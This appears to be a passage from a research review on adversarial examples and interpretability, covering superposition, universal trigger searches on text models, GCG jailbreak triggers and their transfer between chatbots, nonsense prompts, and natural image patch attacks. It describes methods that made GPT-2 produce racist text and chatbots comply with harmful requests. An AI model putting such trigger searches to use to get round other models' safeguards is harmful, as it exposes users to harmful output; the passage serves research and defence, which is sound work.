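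The second experiment tested the reverse effect. They trained models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and these models stored fewer features per dimension than standard models trained at the same sparsity. In the pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard model as in the robust one. Robust models were also often less vulnerable than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount.

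Together these experiments show that, in small networks that copy their input, overlap can cause vulnerability and training against attacks can reduce overlap. A successful attack on these networks causes a larger copying error rather than a wrong label.

### Adversarial training in larger networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure or control its superposition directly. They tested only whether making a network robust reduces a proxy for superposition, the error when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the network's activations. More superposition should make activations harder to rebuild from a few directions, which would raise this error. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. More robust networks had lower reconstruction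 error, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition.

They also counted active autoencoder features in the last stage of a ResNet18. Clean images activated 126 features on average, compared with 351 for images from a multi-step attack and 128 for images from a single-step attack. The multi-step figure fits the idea that attacks work by slightly changing many features at once. But any successful attack has to change the activations somehow, so a higher count is weak evidence that overlap made the attack possible.

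Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found a much smaller effect in a language model, and the results suggest another explanation for it. The experiment continued training GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, with and without attacks on the vectors that represent its input words. Adversarial training cut the extra loss caused by an attack from 1.64 to 0.36, but it lowered the autoencoder's reconstruction error by only 2.65%. When the model had to pick the right one of two names, 26% fewer autoencoder features were active. As the attacks used in training grew stronger, the variation in the activations also became concentrated in fewer dimensions. That alone could make the activations easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped as much as before.

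In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They counted features by training sparse autoencoders and measuring how evenly the total activation is spread over the learned features. The count is 50 if activation is spread equally over 50 features, and lower if a few of them dominate. Their measure of superposition is this count divided by the number of neurons.

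On simple tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased the number of features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't.

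These results contradict the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. They are weaker evidence against the claim that overlap causes vulnerability, because the count does not measure how much any two directions overlap. As long as the count is below the number of neurons, it can rise without any overlap. It also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues advise using it only for comparisons.

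### Attacks that follow the arrangement of classes

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) avoids autoencoders by studying the last step of a classifier, where the weights themselves give a direction for each class. The score for a class is how far the activations extend along its direction.

In their synthetic task, an input contains separate evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass this through a layer with only m dimensions. Because anyone can recompute the correct label after a perturbation, an attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct label does not. The best small change for moving an input from class j to class t is proportional to

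Eᵀ(wₜ − wⱼ),

where E is the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer and w is a class direction. The trained networks stored the evidence for each class along roughly that class's own direction. The formula therefore says that an attack should also alter the evidence for every other class whose direction overlaps with wₜ − wⱼ.

The perturbations that gradient search found matched this formula closely. Their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This match is limited evidence for the role of overlap, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network and would hold without any overlap. The controls are more informative. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions settled at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.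 In another comparison, accuracy under attack was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5. Shi and colleagues note that the first control gives the network more dimensions per class rather than removing overlap at a fixed width.

The same models suggest why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are identical and so are the best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. When the evidence was independent, each training run arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a cycle, the runs produced almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

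Overlap between features complicates the test Crawford and colleagues use to separate features of the data from quirks of one network. The test would classify a perturbation that exploits overlap as a data feature if the sister networks happen to arrange their features alike, and as a quirk if they do not.

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the last step of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. In one example, a perturbation that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For each attack, they compared the effect on every class other than the original and the target with the effect that the overlaps predict. The table gives the average correlation between the two on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, along with the networks' accuracy.

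| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation with predicted pushes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the number of dimensions rose from 20 to 100. Two other architectures showed the same trend. Even without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

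Part of the correlation arises because the network computes every class score from the same few numbers. An attack that changes these numbers to raise the "car" score must also change the other scores, and with two dimensions, those scores can change in only a few ways.

The last column is the bigger difficulty. Accuracy on clean images changes a great deal, but accuracy under attack hardly changes. Stevinson and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity. It also shows that overlap in this layer does not determine how vulnerable the network is. Going from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but attacks still nearly always worked. In the synthetic task, giving each class its own dimension had stopped them completely. Most of the weakness in the image networks must arise before the last step, from overlap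 among unidentified features or from something else.

The explanation of transfer is also limited, because stronger models can't be assumed to arrange their classes in similar ways. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of images, the model classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class directions were evenly spaced in an order that differed from run to run.

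### Fragile patterns and fragile storage

This account and the data-feature account describe different ways a reading can be fragile. The 100 weak coordinates would be fragile even if the network had a neuron for each, because a small change to the input reverses what they indicate. The five features in the pentagon could each be hard to disturb alone but easy to disturb together. Stevinson and colleagues make the same point about a single feature, which may be robust in one arrangement and brittle in another.

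Superposition could also explain why networks contain mixtures like those Goh described, since the reading of feature 1 in the pentagon combines a useful feature with unrelated ones. Engstrom and colleagues' reply to Goh applies here too. Interference between robust features could not by itself produce the fixed-label result, so at least some perturbations must contain fragile patterns that really predict the class. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they did not test this.

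The two kinds of fragility may be connected through adversarial training. In an earlier paper, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Elimadi repeated the toy experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, while standard models kept all 100 at the two highest sparsities. Elimadi concludes that robust training reduces overlap by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. However, the set-up makes this outcome likely. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input size, or roughly 1, which is enough to swamp any of the weak features, since they never exceed 0.2. Whether an image classifier drops features for the same reason is an open question.

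To settle how much interference matters in a large network, researchers would need to reduce the overlap between features without changing the network's size or training data, and then attack it. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this. Shi and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and considered it unresolved whether the mechanism is necessary or common in deep networks generally.

Because features may interfere with each other, a perturbation that makes a network answer "car" doesn't necessarily show what the network associates with cars. In the pentagon, the best attack on feature 1 changes four other features by just as much, and they may have no connection to feature 1 except their place in the layer.

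## Trigger words that change a text model's answer on any input

Image perturbations are hard to describe because they spread across thousands of pixels, but a trigger for a text model is just a few words. A researcher can read it, look up its words in the training data and replace them one at a time. Wallace and colleagues did all of this with the universal triggers they found in 2019. They could explain the triggers for some models well, but could hardly explain the one for GPT-2.

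### Searching over words

The search looks for a trigger a that minimises

E[L(ỹ, f(a; t))],

where t is a text from the dataset, a; t is the trigger followed by that text, ỹ is the answer the search is trying to produce, L is the training loss and E is the average over the dataset.

A model first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient g of the loss with respect to the current word's embedding gives an estimate of what any swap would do:

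estimated change in loss = (new embedding − current embedding) · g.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current word is at (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −2). A candidate at (0, 1) would change the embedding by (−1, 1), so the estimated change in loss is −0.5 − 2 = −2.5. A candidate at (2, 0) would change it by (1, 0), for an estimate of +0.5. The search is for a lower loss, so the first candidate ranks higher. A single gradient calculation is enough to rank the whole vocabulary this way.

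The estimate treats the loss as linear, but two words can lie far apart, so the true change may differ considerably from the estimate. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran the model on the most promising candidates and compared their actual losses. The best word for one position also depends on the words in the others, so they used beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. For question answering, they tried 20 candidates in the first position and kept the five best strings. They then tried 20 candidates in the second position of each string and kept the best five of the resulting 100. After the last position, they repeated the process with new batches of texts until the trigger stopped improving.

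"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" first searches for trigger words on a classifier of movie reviews. The search excluded words that express an opinion, since finding that "amazing" makes a review look positive would teach us little. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. It isn't clear from these words why they work, and searches from different starting points found other triggers that were about equally strong.

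### Word associations in natural language inference

The triggers were much easier to explain for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The first sentence, the premise, describes a scene. The model has to decide whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or could be either true or false (neutral). Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of the hypothesis. When that word was "nobody", accuracy on entailment pairs fell from about 89% to 0.03% for one model and 0.15% for another. The second model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions.

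They then checked how strongly each trigger word was associated with each label in the dataset, using pointwise mutual information:

log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))].

If a third of all hypotheses were contradictions, but 90% of those containing "nobody" were, the ratio would be 0.9/0.333 = 2.7. Its logarithm is positive, which means the word and the label occur together more often than by chance. In the real data, "nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction of any word. The ten triggers listed for contradiction also include "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens", and all ten were above the 97th percentile. Apparently the people who wrote the hypotheses often produced a contradiction by writing that nobody was there or that everyone was asleep. Researchers call such accidental regularities dataset artefacts.

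Wallace and colleagues also picked words by their association with contradiction and used them as triggers without any search. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. This is stronger evidence than the match between triggers and associations, because word associations in the dataset predicted how the model would behave. The "tv" result also answers the objection that "nobody" might really change what a hypothesis means, since it is hard to see how adding "tv" could make a true statement false.

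Other researchers had already found these artefacts by analysing the dataset. The triggers added evidence that trained models rely on the artefacts. Attribution might also have highlighted "nobody", but only in an example that already contained it.

Attacks towards entailment mostly failed. On contradiction pairs, the best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, and nearly all the new errors in the model they examined closely were "neutral" answers. Wallace and colleagues suspected that models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, such as "A man plays a guitar on stage" and "A man plays a guitar". A fixed trigger word appears in few premises, so it can't increase the overlap for most pairs. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the models were not robust to attacks towards entailment, and a search that could copy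 words from each premise might have succeeded.

Artefacts explain some of the triggers for a classifier, but not all. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of small network to classify reviews and news stories. The triggers for convolutional and recurrent networks were mostly words that occur almost entirely in the target class. For example, 2,035 of the 2,108 occurrences of "inedible" in Yelp reviews were in negative reviews, as were 11 of the 12 occurrences of the name "Lawrence" in movie reviews. The third kind of network used self-attention, which computes each word's representation from all the words in the text. Its triggers were much more weakly associated with the target class. Only 8 of the 41 occurrences of "restrain", for instance, were in negative reviews. The five words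 most associated with the target class of movie reviews each changed the answers of the convolutional and recurrent networks on 10% to 50% of examples, but none affected the self-attention network.

### Answer types in question answering

Each question in the SQuAD dataset is about a paragraph, and the answer is a phrase from that paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question and used a search to find the words around it. For "when" questions, the search returned "; its time about january 2014 when may did british". With this string in front of the paragraph, the model answered exactly "january 2014" to 44% of these questions.

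To find out why, they compared several ways of planting the false answer. The table shows how often each succeeded against the model they had used for the search.

| Question type | False answer alone | With associated words | With the search's trigger | Same, question cut to one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% | 100% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% | 100% |
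| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% | 100% |

The column for associated words tests the explanation that worked for SNLI. Wallace and colleagues measured which words tend to occur within four words of a real answer to each type of question. They built 20 random triggers from the ten most strongly associated words, and the table gives the best of these. It always did worse than the trigger found by the search, and except on "who" questions, it did little or no better than the false answer alone. The search's trigger for "why" questions did contain "because", the word most associated with answers to those questions, but it also contained "how", which never occurs just before those answers in the data. Simple word association therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

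The last column supports a different explanation. Earlier work had found that models like this often give the same answer when the question is cut down to its first word, such as "when?". When Wallace and colleagues shortened every question this way, their triggers succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time. They concluded that the model selects a phrase of the right type, such as a date for "when", and chooses the one in the trigger because the words around it seem to fit the question. Those surrounding words evidently work for more than one place name, which supports this conclusion. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the trigger, without a new search, raised the success rate on "where" questions from 46.7% to 49.2%.

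The 100% result shows that the model has a very strong bias toward the trigger's date over any others in the paragraph. It doesn't show that the model ignores the rest of a normal question, because a bare "when?" has no correct answer. With full questions, the triggers failed more than half the time, presumably because the other words pointed to the right answer. The search provided only a clue, and the researchers needed further experiments to work out what it meant.

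### A trigger for GPT-2 that explained little

Wallace and colleagues also attacked the smallest version of GPT-2. They searched for six word fragments that made thirty racist statements more likely. The trigger they found was nonsense except for its last word, the name of an ethnic group. Given only this trigger, the model produced explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. Given only the last word, it did so in 2 of 100. The trigger also worked with the names of other groups.

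This was a serious failure, but the trigger didn't identify a feature behind it. Researchers couldn't look up the fragments in a dataset of labelled examples, or compare them with a known answer as they could if someone had planted the trigger. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed that the model represents the nonsense much as it represents the text the search was trying to produce. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer activations over the words of each trigger or sentence, then reduced the results to fewer dimensions to compare distances. The trigger was close to its target text and to other racist text, and farther from positive sentences about the same ethnic groups.

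Two other triggers were meant to produce claims that the Earth is flat and arguments against vaccination. Each was close to sentences on both sides of its topic. The model sometimes continued them with text supporting the opposite of the intended view, so these triggers seem to have conveyed a topic more reliably than an opinion.

Subhash and colleagues warn that compressing the activations may give an incomplete picture. Using the final layer is also a problem because the model predicts the next word from it, so two inputs that lead to similar text for any reason should have similar activations there. The closeness may therefore show only that the trigger works, without explaining how six fragments produce that effect.

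### Transfer between models

These triggers vary in how well they transfer to other models. "Nobody" cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.5% in a third SNLI model, which Wallace and colleagues had not used in the search. Their GPT-2 trigger produced explicit racism in 58% of samples from a version of the model three times the size. But a SQuAD trigger that succeeded on 48.3% of "who" questions for one model succeeded on only 4.2% for another.

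Some words in a trigger work only on the model used for the search. Wallace and colleagues found that deleting words from the SQuAD triggers always made them less successful on that model but sometimes made them more successful on another. The success rate of one trigger for "where" questions rose from 30.7% to 51.3% on the second model when they shortened it to "where new york where where where", which is also easier to understand. Deleting words and testing on another model can help distinguish behavior that models share from behavior specific to one model, much as sister networks do for image perturbations.

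Transfer may also depend on shared components. Li and colleagues built some of their text classifiers on embeddings already trained on large amounts of text. On Yelp reviews, triggers found on a recurrent network were 80% as successful against a convolutional network with the same embeddings as a direct attack on that network. They had no effect on a convolutional network with different embeddings, although all three models were trained on the same reviews. A trigger that transfers may therefore reflect only the embeddings two models share, not the task. On short movie reviews, however, the triggers worked on both convolutional networks.

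In 2023, other researchers adapted the search to chatbots and called their version greedy coordinate gradient. Its triggers made models comply with harmful requests, and the researchers reported that the triggers often worked on models not used in the search. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 openly available models, repeating the searches with the combinations of models whose triggers had transferred best in the original work. For three of the 13 models, the resulting triggers did not increase the share of harmful replies on average.

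Transfer failed even between two sizes of the same chatbot, Llama 2. Searching for triggers directly on the larger one raised its share of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the earlier success on GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The most resistant models had been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate good answers were much more vulnerable. Most triggers optimised on these models also worked on new requests, both from the collection that supplied the 25 used in the search and from four others. A trigger can therefore work on a wide range of inputs and still be specific to one model.

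Meade and colleagues used only one search method, and they acknowledge that these results don't prove that the resistant models have no triggers in common. Their experiments show that this method does not reliably find such triggers, so a success on one chatbot is poor evidence about chatbots in general.

### Interpreting nonsense prompts

The GPT-2 trigger left open whether optimised nonsense works through a hidden code or through the way models ordinarily process text. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues later studied this with harmless prompts in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), and found that many have unintelligible counterparts that make a model respond similarly. These counterparts also transferred between models, unlike most of the triggers that Meade and colleagues tested. This may be because imitating an ordinary prompt does not require overcoming a model's training to refuse.

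Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined 208 such prompts. Each was ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long and made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage of normal English did. One prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among scraps of punctuation and ended in "they". The model continued with "attack the body's own tissues."

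The researchers deleted and replaced the tokens in each prompt one at a time. In 73% of the prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the output. These tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten places. Other tokens could not be deleted but could be replaced with many unrelated ones. Keywords could be replaced with only a few others, usually with a related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was the hardest to replace, and it usually formed a natural phrase with the start of the continuation. Sometimes a replacement changed the output in a way that made sense. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one prompt, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona.

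The same experiments on the original English passages gave similar results. On average, 61% of their tokens could be removed without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. This is the best evidence against a hidden code, because it suggests that the model also processes normal sentences partly as loose collections of keywords. Word order still matters for both kinds of prompt, since shuffling the tokens almost always eliminated the effect.

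The four authors also marked the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that the prompts are not entirely opaque. But the authors could see the model's output as they made these judgements, and explaining a prompt afterwards is easier than predicting what it will do.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found similar results in more models. They made nonsense versions of ordinary prompts for 17 open models and for a small model trained on children's stories. They then removed each token in turn and measured the change in the model's predictions, a simple form of attribution. In both kinds of prompt, one token, often a punctuation mark, had far more influence than the others. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together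 in the grass." the nonsense version was a list of words such as "Bee", "Bananas" and "dancers", also ending in a full stop. Removing the full stop had the largest effect in both. Attribution therefore identified the most influential token but did little to explain why the two prompts were equivalent.

Melamed and colleagues also trained probes to tell nonsense prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were highly accurate even when they used only a few of a layer's activations, so the models clearly represented the two kinds differently. The researchers then set those activations to zero, expecting this to disrupt the nonsense prompts more. In most layers it disrupted both kinds about equally, so there was no sign that the nonsense prompts depended more on those activations than ordinary ones did. The largest model in these experiments had 3 billion weights, and Rakotonirina and colleagues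 tested models with up to 12 billion, so larger models might behave differently.

If many different prompts produce almost the same output, a prompt's nonsensical wording may reflect the search more than the model. Researchers can avoid nonsense by restricting the search to readable text, as Perez and colleagues did by having a language model write the questions. Readable prompts make it easier to guess which words matter, but researchers still have to change those words to test the guess.

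## Image patches that a person can describe

Several groups have looked for image failures that a person can describe in a sentence, such as "a baseball makes this network mistake a grey whale for a shark", so that they are as easy to test as trigger words. The claim should also hold for other baseballs and other whales, so a few more photographs can show that it is wrong. The usual test is a copy/paste attack, in which researchers paste a picture of one natural object into a photograph of another and check whether the classifier gives the predicted wrong label.

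### Guesses from inside the network

The baseball example comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these on a map with similar activations close together, divided the map into cells, and generated an image for each cell that would produce the cell's average activations. They also estimated which classes each cell supported. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

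Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches on 1,000 photographs for each of several pairs of classes. The label changed to the class they had predicted in about two out of five photographs, or about half if they chose the best corner and size for the patch. A pasted object also hides part of the original one, which could change the label by itself, so they compared each patch with a patch of random noise. They warn that some pairs of classes yield no such patch, and that they tested only one network.

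In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied single neurons in a network that recognises scenes. For each neuron, they searched for a logical formula, built from labelled concepts, that was true in the parts of images where the neuron was most active. One formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They scored each formula by taking the area where it was true and the neuron was active, and dividing it by the area where either was the case. With formulas of up to ten concepts, the average score was only 0.099, so most formulas were rough guesses that needed testing.

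Mu and Andreas found that a neuron for non-blue water contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a photograph blue, the label changed to "grotto", both in the network they had examined and in others. Another neuron responded to ice and igloos and contributed to "clean room". When they pasted an igloo into a corridor, the original network produced the label "clean room" but the others did not. They concluded that the first error reflects a bias in the training data and the second a peculiarity of one network. Comparing sister networks allows the same distinction to be made for perturbations.

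They also applied the method to a text model trained on SNLI, and found a neuron that responded to "nobody" in the hypothesis. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly predicted "contradiction". Wallace and colleagues had found the same weakness by searching over words, without examining individual neurons.

### Optimising a generator instead of pixels

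Both methods depend on someone noticing a suspicious picture or formula. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) instead searched directly for a patch that causes a chosen mistake. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) had already made patches that work in any scene, but they optimised the pixels, which produces patches that are hard to describe. Casper's group optimised the latents, or internal values, of an image generator. Small changes to latents tend to alter shapes, colours and textures, which people can describe.

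The search looks for a change δ to the latents that minimises

E[L(f(x with patch g(δ)), t)] + R(g(δ)),

where g(δ) is the patch the generator produces, f the target classifier, t the class it should wrongly give, and L the training loss. E averages over photographs x, places to paste the patch, and random distortions such as blur and rotation. A patch therefore can't depend on one photograph or one exact position. R is a penalty that, in the basic version, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

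We learn little from a patch that makes a classifier label a bee as a fly if the patch is simply a picture of a fly. For "disguised" patches, R therefore has three more terms. They favour patches that a second network, trained to spot generated images, classifies as real, that a classifier confidently assigns to some class, and that it does not assign to t. Casper and colleagues compared seven variants, and patches made by optimising pixels directly were the least effective. They also printed the ten best of 100 disguised patches and photographed them beside everyday objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 31%, more than half of what it had been on screen.

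The procedure for describing and testing a weakness then has four steps:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly, and generate several patches that turn one into the other.
2. Look for something the patches have in common. For bee and fly, it was coloured circles.
3. State a guess: a bee together with colourful balls looks like a fly to this network.
4. Find a natural object that fits the description, paste it into photographs of bees, and see whether the label changes.

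A traffic light fits the description. The network classified one photograph as a bee with 55% confidence, then as a fly with 97% confidence after the researchers pasted in a traffic light. This result is striking, but it doesn't show how often such attacks work. The published averages for each attack cover only the six photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object most increased confidence in the target class, and the researchers allowed themselves up to ten natural patches for each attack. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

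The choice of source class matters. For comparison, the researchers generated images that maximised the network's output for "fly" without using any images of bees, and saw little in them that resembled a traffic light. A patch search also suggested that adding something blue would make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but images optimised for "African elephant" were no bluer than those optimised for "Indian elephant". Pictures of what a network associates with a class can therefore miss the features it uses to distinguish that class from a similar one.

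### Replacing the human step: SNAFUE

A person still had to interpret the patches and choose the objects. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduces SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings), a method that automates both steps. An embedding here is the list of activations an image produces in the target classifier's last layer before the output.

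SNAFUE generates 30 synthetic patches for a source class and a target class and keeps the ten most effective. It compares their embeddings with those of 265,457 natural images and takes the 300 most similar to any of the ten, excluding images for which the classifier's top ten predictions include the target class. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class and returns the ten that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target class.

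The comparison gives more weight to synthetic patches that fool the classifier well, and less to activations that vary from patch to patch. An activation that averages 2 over the ten patches with a standard deviation of 0.5 keeps 75% of its weight, and one whose standard deviation exceeds its average gets none. Using the embeddings to narrow the natural images to 300 candidates also cuts the number of classifier runs for each pair of classes to 15,000. Trying every natural image in all 50 photographs would take about 13 million. With this reduction, generating the synthetic patches takes most of the time.

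Casper and colleagues knew of nine earlier copy/paste attacks on classifiers trained on ImageNet, three of them from the activation atlases and three from their own 2021 work. SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine pairs of classes without human help. In most cases the patches showed features similar to the ones people had found, and SNAFUE also found new ones.

They then ran the method on 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five it was most often confused with. Many of the resulting patches were easy to describe. Patches showing cats made the classifier label envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. These errors probably come from things that often appear together in the training photographs. Others seem to come from resemblance, such as black and white birds that produced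 "killer whale" and red cars that produced "fiddler crab".

Most of the patches were unreliable. Of the 50,000 that SNAFUE returned, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded on at least half of the source photographs. The researchers also cut patches from photographs of the target class itself and screened them in the same proportion, and 10.4% of those succeeded. Even patches of the real target seldom succeed, so 6.9% is better than it sounds. This comparison doesn't show how much the synthetic patches contribute. Measuring that would require screening 300 natural images chosen at random. Varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference, which the researchers attribute to redundancy among them.

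The method did much worse when the two classes had little in common. In a test with ten kinds of clothing and ten traffic-related objects, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the source photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. More than half of the natural patches worked on at least one photograph, but a single success is weak evidence about a class.

Describing the results can also be difficult. The patches that turned one brown dog breed (redbone) into another (vizsla) contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered. Some patches for "Indian elephant" showed African elephants. The researchers used a captioning model and ChatGPT to describe sets of patches. This worked for the cats and the children, but the description of the black and white birds left out their colours.

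### Does the patch work through what people see in it?

Casper's groups concede that their synthetic patches, too, may work through hidden motifs, and the 2021 work contains a possible example. One patch for "pufferfish" clearly depicted a crane, and the network classified it as a crane at full size. But the patch also had some of a pufferfish's colours and patterning, which may become more prominent when the patch is shrunk to fit into a photograph. In that case, it would be wrong to conclude that adding a crane makes the network label a photograph "pufferfish".

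Testing with natural objects addresses this because nobody optimised the photograph of the traffic light. If the synthetic patches had worked only because of a pattern hidden in their texture, the photograph would be unlikely to contain it. In the clothing experiment, the synthetic patches usually worked but their natural neighbours usually didn't, so the resemblance that SNAFUE measured did not capture enough of what made the patches effective. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the problem is with SNAFUE or with copy/paste attacks between unrelated classes.

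A positive answer is weaker evidence when the researchers select the natural images by how well they fool the classifier. Suppose 3% of natural images fool it for assorted reasons. About nine of 300 candidates would then do so, enough to fill nearly all ten places. The ten selected images might well still share a visible theme, because SNAFUE chose the candidates for their similarity to the same few patches. Natural photographs can also contain non-robust features, so an unaltered image may still fool the classifier through a pattern that people don't notice.

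The test also doesn't show which property of the object matters. A traffic light has coloured circles, but also a dark rectangular case and a vertical row of lights. To separate these, a researcher would have to settle on a description first, collect new pictures using only that description, and compare them with similar pictures that lack the property. Nobody knows the right description of a natural failure in advance, so Casper and colleagues later planted trojans with known triggers to test such tools.

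### Diffusion models and language-model agents

More recent searches use diffusion models, which produce more realistic pictures than earlier generators. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for photographs in which a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, sees an object that isn't there. Their search adjusts the input to a diffusion model to minimise

−log p("Yes") − log(1 − p(object detected)).

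DASH searches for images with a low score, −ln(p) − ln(1 − q). Here p is the probability that the target model answers "Yes" to a question such as "Can you see a dining table in this image?", and q is a separate object detector's probability that the image contains a table. An image of a real table might have p = 0.99 and q = 0.95, for a score of 3.0. An image without a table that misleads the model might have p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, for a score of 0.16. DASH then retrieves real photographs similar to the low-scoring images from a collection of billions, keeps those that also mislead the model, and looks for more like them.

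This produced more than 950,000 photographs, in over 19,000 clusters, for 380 kinds of object and three models. One model, PaliGemma, detected leopards in pictures of beads. People checked 3,800 of PaliGemma's photographs and found that 5.2% did contain the object and another 7.8% were unclear.

Augustin and colleagues also measured what the optimisation adds by comparing two versions of their method. Both start from the same 50 text prompts per object, written by a language model, but only one optimises images against the target model. For PaliGemma, the version with optimisation found 3,895 clusters and the other found 1,892. The clusters found from text alone were mostly easy to guess, such as fireboats for "water cannon", while those that needed optimisation were often hard to explain. The researchers suggest that the leopard error arises because "leopard beads" exist, but they did not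 test this. The errors also depend on the model and the wording of the question. Between 9% and 67% of the photographs found for one model misled another, and PaliGemma made the mistake on only 31% of the photographs found for it when the question resembled one from its training.

Other methods edit a photograph until the classifier's label changes. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution to choose the region to edit, then combines the classifier's adversarial gradient with a diffusion model so that the change is visible and meaningful. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model and lets users switch named concepts on and off. Each edit then comes with a description, but only in terms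 of the concepts built into the system.

The search can also take place in language. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a questioner trained by reinforcement learning to ask a vision-language model questions that the model gets wrong. The questioner found 126 failures, while the best alternative found 109, and its questions grew more complex during training.

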